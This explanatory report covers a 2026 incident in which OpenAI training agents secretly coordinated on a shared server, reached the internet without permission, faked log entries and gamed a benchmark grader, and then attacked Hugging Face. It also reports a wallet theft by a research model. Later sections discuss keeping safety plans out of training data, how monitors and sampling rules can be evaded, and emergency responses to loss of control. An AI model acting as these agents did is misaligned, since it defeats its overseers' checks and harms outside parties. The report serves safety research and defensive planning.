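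According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May agents in training found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server, although the company meant them to work separately. Late that month, one of its teams noticed this message board and some forbidden internet use, but the leaders who handled a security response in early July did not know about the board. A monitoring tool had raised another alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided the test could continue.

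On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and blamed an autonomous AI system. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

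*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The transcripts included the reasoning the models write out as they work. Any statement about what an agent believed or wanted rests on that text, which may not show everything that influenced the agent's behaviour.

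The agents seem to have been trying to pass the benchmark. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had got each answer, so they looked for information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues think this search was the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which many agents also hoped to find there. The grader actually checked only the answers, so the agents could have got full marks days earlier.

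thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, quotes Justin Bullock calling the incident "a loss-of-control scenario". Nobody was in control of the agents for several days, but OpenAI could stop the test runs once it knew about them. The incident therefore probably falls short of the Safety Report's definition. It is closer to a category that Gruetzemacher has for lesser failures, in which people still have a straightforward way to regain control.

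It is harder to say whether the incident was more like an accident or an attack by an adversary. Many systems coordinated in a way nobody had designed, which fits Gruetzemacher's description of an accident. But after OpenAI broke the connections between them in early July, the coordination returned within about a day of the tests restarting. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, those still running did little about it. A human intruder who lost access would probably suspect that he had been discovered, but one agent guessed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the message board that its access no longer worked.

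Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes two experts who disagree about whether the agents had gone rogue, though mostly over what "rogue" means. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, says they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. For a defender, a more useful distinction is Samuel Hammond's, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, between AI that merely misbehaves and AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Astral Codex Ten counts this incident as misbehaviour.

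The agents resemble the thief at the water plant who wants copper cable and doesn't care about cutting off the water. Their aim only partly conflicted with OpenAI's, so giving them an acceptable way to stop might have prevented the attack. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. Like storing the cable somewhere else, this would remove a reason to attack, but it would not help against a system that wanted to escape as an end in itself.

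### Did the agents try to avoid detection?

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. They usually dealt with a check when it blocked their next step. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the grader.

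The agents discussed all this openly in their written reasoning and showed no sign of trying to disguise it. OpenAI was not monitoring that reasoning during these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it is judging with hindsight.

But some agents gave malicious files dull, misleading descriptions. One considered keeping a method off the message board because the service might fix the weakness if the whole swarm used it. That is the closest any of these agents came to acting like a saboteur who anticipates how the guards will respond. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His remark fits either view, because an intruder might be cautious to avoid doing damage or to avoid setting off alarms.

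In an online discussion, one commenter said the AIs did not seem to care about avoiding eventual detection. Kyle O'Brien, who is building an AI safety lab, asked whether enough public information was available to say so. He suggested the AIs might have tried to hide and done it badly. If so, he said, a more capable model with the same inclination would be harder to catch.

The investigators' findings count somewhat against O'Brien's suggestion, because even a clumsy attempt to hide from people should appear in the written reasoning. But the findings can't rule it out. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they worried that its readings were too charitable. They also did not examine what happened after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

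The agents may also have ignored people because, for most of that week, nobody was trying to stop them, so they had little reason to plan against interference. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the AI would have resisted if OpenAI had been about to turn it off and spoil its score. We can't tell from this incident, because the agents apparently did not know that anyone might turn them off.

### How AI compares with human attackers

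The table separates what people observed in the July incident from what they only suspect AI systems might do.

| | Observed in July 2026 | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Agents studied the benchmark's published paper and code, but misjudged how OpenAI would grade them | A system uses its developer's emergency plan to choose its moves |
| Speed | On the busiest day, the agents together averaged at least one action every 11 seconds | A system does irreversible damage before anyone can respond |
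| Copying | OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents | A system copies itself to other machines and hides there |
| Patience | Some agents worked for days on tasks they thought impossible | A system behaves well for months while it waits for an opportunity |
| Coordination | Agents divided up work and shared files, but sometimes got in one another's way | Copies of a system work together against human responders without anyone noticing |
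| Deterrence | Agents expected a check on cheating and tried to defeat it | Strong defences persuade a system not to attempt a takeover |

Much of the agents' speed came from their numbers. Several hundred human hackers could also manage an action every 11 seconds, but a gang that size could hardly form in a few hours, and the police would have a good chance of finding an informer in it. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and a few refused on ethical grounds. Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered telling a human about the attack, and none of them told anyone. Defenders who are used to tip-offs from human plotters may therefore get fewer from AI systems.

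An individual agent can't wait long, because it stops when it has used up its computing allowance. But the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with a much larger allowance, so the work outlasted the agent that began it. Gruetzemacher imagines a more deliberate strategy, in which a system hides copies of itself on people's home devices, leaves a program to follow the news, and restarts when the authorities relax their emergency measures. Nobody has reported an AI doing this, but if one did, Woo's model of terrorists who wait for security to relax would apply to AI too.

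Gruetzemacher hopes that good preparation will deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making the result harder to predict. He adds that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. The July agents offer a little evidence on this point. Several agents near the end of their allowances agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Threatening to end their runs would presumably have done little to deter them.

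The agents' response to the grader is also discouraging. They expected it to check their methods, so they spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. Similarly, moderate protection can make an attacker try harder in Zhuang and Bier's model. However, the agents were trying to get a score, and a system with different aims might react differently to the risk of failure.

### Adaptation without a plan

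A defender can also face adaptation that no AI system planned. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader misses some kind of cheating, training will reward it.

Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's attempts are honest, 8 per cent cheat in a way that a monitor detects, and 2 per cent cheat in a way that it misses. Honest attempts score 0.5 on average, detected cheating scores 0, and undetected cheating scores 1. If each kind's share of the next round is proportional to its current share times its average score, detected cheating disappears after one round. Undetected cheating doubles relative to honest work each round and makes up 59 per cent of attempts after six rounds.

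The monitor has raised no alerts since the first round, so the developer may think the problem is solved. But a model can learn to evade a monitor without ever having considered it. Real training is messier than this example, but it can have the same effect, much as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria they can't kill. The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, warns that developers who act on a monitor's alerts risk training models to evade it, and advises them to fix the underlying causes.

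OpenAI's investigation supports part of this account. During a training run that contributed to the research model, complex kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the grading code, became more common, and training then reinforced them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original and got a high score. Forbidden messages between agents also became more common during training.

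These findings are good evidence that training can reward models for getting around an obstacle. They don't show that training had taught the models to hide from monitors, and the agents' openness in their written reasoning suggests that it hadn't. But the findings may help explain why the message board came back so quickly in July. Erasing the messages didn't change what the model had already learned, and OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the board had trained while an earlier one existed.

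Selection can prepare a model only for the checks used in training, so developers could hold one check out and use it only to measure the model's behavior. This protection is weaker against a language model than a similar one would be against bacteria, because a model can read about a new check and reason about how to pass it.

### Persistence and foresight

OpenAI tightened its security in August. But on 20 September, another agent, which was working on an information-search task, reached the internet without permission and sent queries to a public chatbot (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. The agent ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got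 online*. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 11 days after the agents had returned to the internet.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an earlier, less serious case from 26 June. A research model needed tokens to test a trading app. When it couldn't get them free, it took some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value.

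Both agents apparently found a way around an obstacle. A system that tries enough routes may find one that the designers overlooked, even if it knows nothing about them or their latest repairs. For a fence, it hardly matters whether an intruder studied the guards or just pushed every panel until one gave way. Foresight matters more for defences that depend on how people react. A persistent system might set off the same alarm many times by accident, but only one that anticipates how the guards will react would do it to wear them down, or behave well until they went home.

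The July agents did anticipate the grader. They read what they could find, inferred what check they would probably face, and prepared to defeat it. Their conclusion was wrong, but a saboteur reasons about guards in much the same way. It would be rash to assume that such agents can't anticipate people. They may just have had little reason to, and that could change if a person became the main obstacle to a task.

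Researchers could test this by letting an agent discover that someone intends to shut it down. But the agent may behave well because it suspects a test, and might behave differently in ordinary use. Suspicion doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, since the July agents cheated even though they knew they were taking a benchmark.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the July agents ran without those protections, and an escaped system might too.

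Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. An AI that was good at anticipating people would probably not discuss its plans where they could read them. If later models stop writing about how to get past checks, developers will have to find out whether the models have stopped trying or have learned to hide it.

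## Should safety plans be kept off the internet and out of AI training data?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had studied the benchmark's published paper and code to work out how OpenAI would grade them. Later models may not have to look for such clues, because their pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns, comes largely from the internet, where AI safety researchers publish plans for catching and stopping misaligned AI. In 2022 one of those researchers, Peter S. Park, argued that they should stop posting sensitive plans there.

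### Park's argument

Park expected that the company that built the first AI with broadly human abilities would train it on as much text as possible, probably the whole internet and perhaps even private Google Docs. So researchers should assume that the AI will have learned whatever they have posted online.

If safety plans are online or in training data, a misaligned system could use them against the people who wrote them. Suppose developers intend to shut a model down and retrain it if they see a certain warning sign. A model with access to this plan can hide the sign, and the developers will think the model is safe. Published details of the security around a test environment might also help a model escape from it.

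Park accepted that some strategies, such as the best strategy in chess, still work when the opponent knows them. But in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the next move always wins. Park thought many real conflicts are more like rock-paper-scissors, because the two sides act at the same time or can't see everything the other is doing.

He concluded that researchers should use the internet mainly for recruitment and advocacy, and keep any research that might be sensitive off it. His model was the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb.

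Park was at least 80 per cent confident that posting a safety plan reduces its value, but highly uncertain by how much. He also gave a "highly speculative" estimate of at least a 5 per cent chance that shifting to Manhattan Project-style secrecy would reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes more per dollar than anything the effective altruism movement had funded, except bringing new people into the field. The 80 per cent figure lends little support to his case, because critics could agree that posting a plan reduces its value and still think the reduction is too small to matter.

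About a month later, Park asked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released, to list AI safety plans and say how an AI might exploit them. It did, and also suggested ways to deceive particular researchers. Park saw this as support for his prediction. One critic replied that the exchange "doesn't address any cruxes", meaning the points on which the disagreement depended. Another said the dispute was over whether it was worth the drawbacks to keep a misaligned AI from using the plans, since hardly anyone had doubted that it could use them. The demonstration is now mostly of historical interest, because nobody disputes that current models know this literature. It also showed only that a model could describe weaknesses when asked, which is far from exploiting them unasked.

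### Should a good plan need secrecy?

One objection to keeping safety plans secret, following Kerckhoffs's rule for ciphers, is that a plan is bad if it fails once the AI knows about it. Park agreed that researchers should look for plans that work whatever the opponent does, but he expected much of the benefit to come from plans that depend on randomness and secrecy.

His own example supports a narrower kind of secrecy than he proposed. Like the airport police, a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random needs to hide only the next choice. A developer could therefore announce that staff read one in 20 of an agent's work sessions, chosen at random. If the agent needs ten sessions to do something harmful, and any one of them would reveal the plan, staff have about a 40 per cent chance of catching it. Knowing the sampling rate doesn't help the agent unless it can use fewer sessions.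 But if it learns that staff never read sessions shorter than a minute, it can avoid being caught by working only in shorter sessions. The developer can safely publish the sampling rate but not the exemption, which it would do better to remove.

Some checks stop working once a model knows about them. For instance, a developer might leave a fake password where a model will find it, to test whether it misbehaves. A model that has read a description of the test may recognise it and behave well. The developer can replace the scenario, but only if staff notice that it has leaked.

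### How many systems would the plans help?

The critic who said that the real dispute was about cost also argued that secrecy helps only against a misaligned system that could do serious damage if it knew the plans but couldn't do similar damage if it didn't. The critic expected few systems to need the plans to do such damage, since an AI that could take over the world could presumably work out for itself how people would try to stop it.

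Park answered that this would be true if AI improved very fast, but that he expected slower progress. Suppose a system needs a capability score of 100 to do serious damage, but only 90 if it has read the plans. If scores rise by 60 points a year, keeping the plans secret gains only two months. If they rise by 5 points a year, it gains two years, during which a company might train several models and learn from each.

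Nobody can measure the gap on such a scale, but the July incident suggests that some AI systems fall within it. The agents could break into a company's systems, yet they were wrong about how the grader worked. But the incident also gives a reason to doubt that secrecy always helps. If the outside investigators are right that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the grader, publishing a description of it might have prevented the attack, because the agents already knew how to get answers it would accept.

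The gap probably also depends on the kind of information. A capable model can infer that its developer reads some of its work, because employers check employees' work in the same way, but it can't easily infer which sessions the developer skips.

### What secrecy would cost

Secrecy would make it harder for safety researchers to build on one another's work and attract newcomers. Park called this a real trade-off and said he had become interested in the problem through online forums himself. But he thought people overrate the internet's contribution to innovation, because economists had struggled to find its effects in productivity statistics. He added that the Manhattan Project had innovated quickly in secret.

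Neither reply is very convincing. Statistics for a whole economy are weak evidence about a small field whose members are scattered across companies, universities and countries. The Manhattan Project had a single military command and guarded sites, but Soviet spies still obtained its secrets. AI companies also can't hide how monitoring tools work from a model that helps staff build them, even if nobody posts the plans.

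One commenter suggested a less demanding version of Park's idea, in which researchers would try to keep only the details of audits out of training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes leaving the research online and having developers filter it out of their training data. They would remove methods for detecting and neutralising misaligned AI, and anything that could teach a model how it works. The crudest version would drop the main alignment forums and a large archive of machine-learning papers. Researchers could keep publishing as before, but the protection would depend on every developer choosing to filter, including those whose models anyone can download.

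### Two ways a model could learn from a plan

A model could learn from published safety work how people will check it, and then avoid the checks. Training on many accounts of AI systems lying, cheating and resisting shutdown could also lead it to act the same way, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Hiding the details of a monitor helps only with the first problem. The second could come from science fiction as easily as from technical papers.

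Haskins, Chughtai and Engels report that models hid more of their reasoning after learning, from documents, that people were monitoring it, with one model's rate of undetected deception rising from 1.7 to 25.7 per cent. The effect was weaker on a harder task, and it is unclear how much a model would learn from scattered mentions of monitoring in ordinary web text.

Evidence of the second comes from *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers trained some models on invented documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and others on documents saying that Claude never does it. None of the documents contained demonstrations of reward hacking. In one test,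 the models had to write a persuasive phone review from a list of specifications, a task that encouraged exaggeration.

In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5 per cent after the second. In Haiku, a version of Claude, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set or fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. One of the other models showed no increase. Serious cheating was much rarer. Haiku tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09 per cent of cases after the first set of documents, compared with 0.02 per cent without them.

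Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or nearly zero, and the remaining differences were small. But in another experiment, the team first trained models in a way that suppressed their interest in rewards, then put them in an environment that encouraged cheating. Models that had earlier been trained on the documents about a cheating Claude became substantially more focused on reward than the others. Ordinary training may therefore hide a tendency that returns when later training rewards it.

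These experiments used far more text than any real discussion of a single threat is likely to supply, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 44 million words. A researcher who writes a few posts about a new kind of misbehaviour therefore has little reason to fear that the posts will cause it.

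### What happens when developers filter the data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested self-fulfilling misalignment by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they differed only in the material about AI in their training data. For one model, the team used a keyword list to filter out about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, removing most discussion of AI along with unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

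The team then gave the models 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The invented documents covered situations from the first group of questions but not the second.

| Training data | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
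|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. O'Brien, who worked on the study, says the team did not make filtering a central recommendation because the gain was modest. A fall from 40 to 22 per cent may be more than modest, but he also points out that the test was simple. Choosing the better of two answers is much easier than behaving well through days of work on a hard task.

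The drop from 45 to 9 per cent could partly reflect practice, because the team had produced nearly 3,000 good examples for each question in that group. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent on the other questions is better evidence, but the same AI system wrote both groups, so they may be similar.

The advantage persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on examples of good behaviour gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. If so, removing every account of misbehaviour from the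 training data could make a model harder to correct.

The good examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Writers can do this without describing a real monitor, and probably should, because a story that explains exactly how the developers would have caught the AI might teach the model how the monitoring works as well as how to behave.

None of these results show whether a filtered model would be worse at evading checks. Tice and colleagues still see a role for filtering in preventing evasion, because detailed discussion of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when they are watching.

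### Can a filter keep a model ignorant?

Experiments on filtering dangerous science out of training data give some idea of whether a filter could hide the checks from a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from models' training data, then tried to teach the models the subject. The filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed after less than a tenth as much training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

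Other teams have had more mixed results. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell only from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering works better on larger models. In a test that removed medical tokens (words or parts of words), a model with 1.8 billion parameters learned medicine as poorly as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computing.

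Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter out papers describing effective ways for an AI to scheme, deceive or sabotage. But a filter for safety plans would probably work less well than one for biology, because a model can infer a good deal about monitoring from what it knows of auditors, prison guards and computer security, whereas it can't infer which mutation makes a virus spread through the air. Safety plans are also harder to identify by their vocabulary, because words like "monitor" and "shutdown" appear in millions of harmless documents.

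Filtering also fails if the model can look up the material. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the passage.

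They note that a search tool adds little danger in such cases, because a person who can use it doesn't need the model's help. This is somewhat reassuring if the threat is a person trying to build a weapon, but not if it is a misaligned AI, which would be searching on its own behalf. A filtered model might still be safer, because it would have to think to look for the plan, and its searches may leave a record that staff can check. But a developer who gives an agent internet access should assume it can read any published plan it finds.

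### Safety researchers need informed models

A model with no knowledge of AI safety can't help much with safety research. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* proposes the opposite of filtering. Researchers would collect records of their own work so that developers could train models to assist them. Promising sources include document editing histories, screen recordings and conversations between researchers. A misaligned assistant trained on these records would have learned both the finished plans and the doubts that researchers had left out of them.

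O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep control of their models could filter dangerous science out of the training data, then let only trusted users connect the model to a database of it. The same arrangement might work for monitoring research. A model would normally know little about the subject, but a safety team could give it the relevant papers for a particular project and withdraw them afterwards. Filtering is unreliable against an agent with a search tool because models make good use of what they are given to read, but here that ability would help the safety team.

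Keeping safety plans out of training data would work best for narrow technical details. A model that had read nothing about AI risk would advise governments poorly on the subject, and might miss a danger in its own work that an informed model would point out.

### Incident reports as training data

Accounts of real incidents are harder to classify, because they describe both what an AI did and what its developers failed to notice. O'Brien points out that future models will learn from detailed reports on the July attack unless developers filter them out. He thinks it is unclear how much these reports would help a misaligned model.

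Published incident reports help defenders. Other companies can use them to check, for example, whether their own agents could pass messages through a shared server, and researchers can look for patterns that no single company would see. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that incident reporting produces data on how often incidents occur and what they are like, which can inform other parts of risk management.

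How much a report helps a misaligned model depends partly on whether the developer has fixed the fault it describes. If engineers have closed the route that agents used to reach the internet, an account of it is of little use against that company, though other companies may still have the same gap. A report that the company's monitor can't read a certain kind of file is useful to an agent until someone improves the monitor. A developer could therefore warn other companies privately at once, publish the account after a repair, and leave out weaknesses that remain. It should also set a date for publishing the weaknesses it left out, since it could otherwise cite an unfinished repair to say nothing for years.

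### What the disclosure laws require

California law prevents large developers of the most advanced AI models from keeping their safety plans entirely private. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires them to publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must describe how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether to deploy a model, respond to critical safety incidents and protect unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Developers therefore have to explain publicly how they deal with a model that evades control, and such a model may well read the explanation.

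New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers nearly the same subjects as California's law but is worded more strongly. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer that fails to publish a proper framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

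Both laws let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must state in the published version what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full text for five years.

Neither list of reasons mentions AI systems as readers. But a rule about which sessions staff don't read would probably qualify on cybersecurity or public safety grounds, so the conflict between the laws and Park's advice is smaller than it first appears. The laws mainly require companies to publish their general approach, which a capable model could probably guess anyway.

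The same exceptions could also hide poor work, which is the harder problem. Suppose a company monitors only a tenth of the agents it uses internally. It might remove the figure so the agents don't learn it, or to avoid embarrassment, and an outsider couldn't tell which. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that openly redacts a number hasn't necessarily misled anyone. The redaction rules also don't specify who may inspect the full text.

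Outside assessors could fill this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists evidence they might examine inside a company, including the share of agent activity the company monitors, the rules for choosing which activity to monitor, sample records of agents' work, and the running monitoring system. The assessors could then tell the public whether the coverage was adequate without revealing the rules.

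New York and California keep reports of actual incidents confidential. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2028 officials will publish only anonymous, combined information about them each year. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

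This keeps the most useful details away from future models but may also keep them from other developers. Both states can pass reports to other government bodies. An annual summary may show that models evaded monitoring four times, but not which weakness they used. Companies that want to learn from one another will still need to share the details voluntarily.

### Sorting the information

The case for secrecy is strong for a few kinds of information and weak for most of the rest.

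| Information | How it could help or influence a misaligned model | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General research on AI risk, and fiction about it | The model might imitate the behaviour described | Publish it, and add examples of good behaviour to training data |
| Safety frameworks, including who can order a shutdown | It learns the general approach, much of which it could guess | Publish them |
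| Methods for detecting deception | It may learn what to hide | Publish most of them, but consider filtering detailed accounts from training data |
| Sampling choices, alarm settings and gaps in monitoring | It learns when and where it can act unseen | Withhold them from the public and show them to assessors |
| Test scenarios still in use | It recognises the test and behaves well | Withhold them, and replace them after a leak |
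| Incident reports | It learns which methods worked and what people missed | Warn other developers at once, and publish after repairs |

Research on detection methods is the hardest case. Other scientists have to read about a method to find its flaws, and a method that nobody outside one company has tested may not work at all. Filtering the papers out of training data is a reasonable compromise because people can still read them. But it gives only partial protection, so developers should also test their monitors on models that have read the papers.

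A sampling rule that changes every month will be out of date by the time a model has learned it from pretraining data, because developers collect that data before they release the model. But an agent that can search the company's files could find the current rule without being trained on it, so staff should keep that rule on a system the agent can't read.

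## Which emergency measures still work if the AI expects them?

An AI system could guess much of an emergency plan without having read it. If the system got out of control, people would presumably try to cut its power, disconnect it from the network and delete any copies. Some of these measures would work even if the system expected them, just as a good lock stops a burglar who knows it is there, but others work only if they take the system by surprise.

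### Four proposals

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) was an early attempt to plan for loss of control. It examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, drawing on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Four later proposals differ in how much they assume the AI will react to what people do.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) look for gaps in preparation and find no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. They count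 deception and self-preservation among the warning signs, but most of their advice would be just as useful against a runaway program with no aims.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence services use to spot a coming attack. It lists seven indicators, including scheming, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5. The signs appear only in research at Level 1, while by Level 5 the means of control have failed and harm is spreading. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed an outside company, and measurable harm is one of the signs of Level 4.

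An AI system that reacts to being monitored could also mislead the people who set the warning level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour to look better. They treat evidence of strategic concealment as another sign of Level 4, but people find it only when the concealment fails. The warning level might therefore fall as models get better at hiding. Flood warnings don't have this problem, because a river doesn't change its behaviour when it is measured.

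*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a playbook from Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), sorts loss-of-control incidents by severity and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and may require very large resources to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. To prevent the worse kinds, Stix and colleagues would restrict where people use AI, what it can access and what it has permission to do.

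They allow for a system that reacts, because they expect future AI to manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. But they also argue that once AI systems have enough access to cause a disaster, some malfunction will eventually start one, so every deployment is "a roll of the dice". That describes software faults well, but a misaligned system could wait for a favourable moment rather than fail at random.

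Only Gruetzemacher makes the AI's reaction the main basis for choosing a response.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

The circuit breakers he recommends for accidents are automatic, pre-arranged cut-offs that stop a runaway process without anyone having to find the cause first, and that can be reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. A breaker should also fail safe, so that the AI system is disconnected if the breaker itself breaks. After a reset, systems would start in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them.

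He proposes responding to an adversary by escalation, with each more severe step requiring approval from a higher level of authority. He borrows the idea from nuclear strategy, where such steps also signal resolve. Here they mostly keep the response proportionate and establish who may order what. Each step stays in force until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting restrictions too soon could return everyone to the original danger.

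The hardest part is verifying that the rogue system is gone. Suppose officials want to reconnect a network of 10,000 machines and inspect 300 of them at random. If the system is still on 100 machines, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it is on only one, their chance is 3 per cent. Random inspection can therefore show that the system remains on few machines at most, but it cannot rule out that some are still infected.

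Gruetzemacher leaves verification methods out of his framework, although escalation depends on them. He notes that governments could be almost certain of success if they replaced the affected hardware or never lifted the restrictions. He doubts they would do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. Another option is to build an AI that hunts down the rogue one, but he expects it would need to be as unconstrained as its target.

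Circuit breakers are much easier to introduce than escalation, since industries already accept similar devices, while escalation needs a system of national-security authority. Because responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, it seems sensible to let the breakers trip immediately and reset them only once someone can explain what happened.

### Severity, cost and false alarms

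Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three classes, according to how much infrastructure it would be worth shutting down to stop them.

| Class | Steps against an adversary | Circuit breakers for an accident | Likely cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at set points | Disruption to one data centre at most |
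| 1 | Shutting down parts of the network, denying access to computing hardware | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | Severe economic damage, and supply shortages if it lasts for days |
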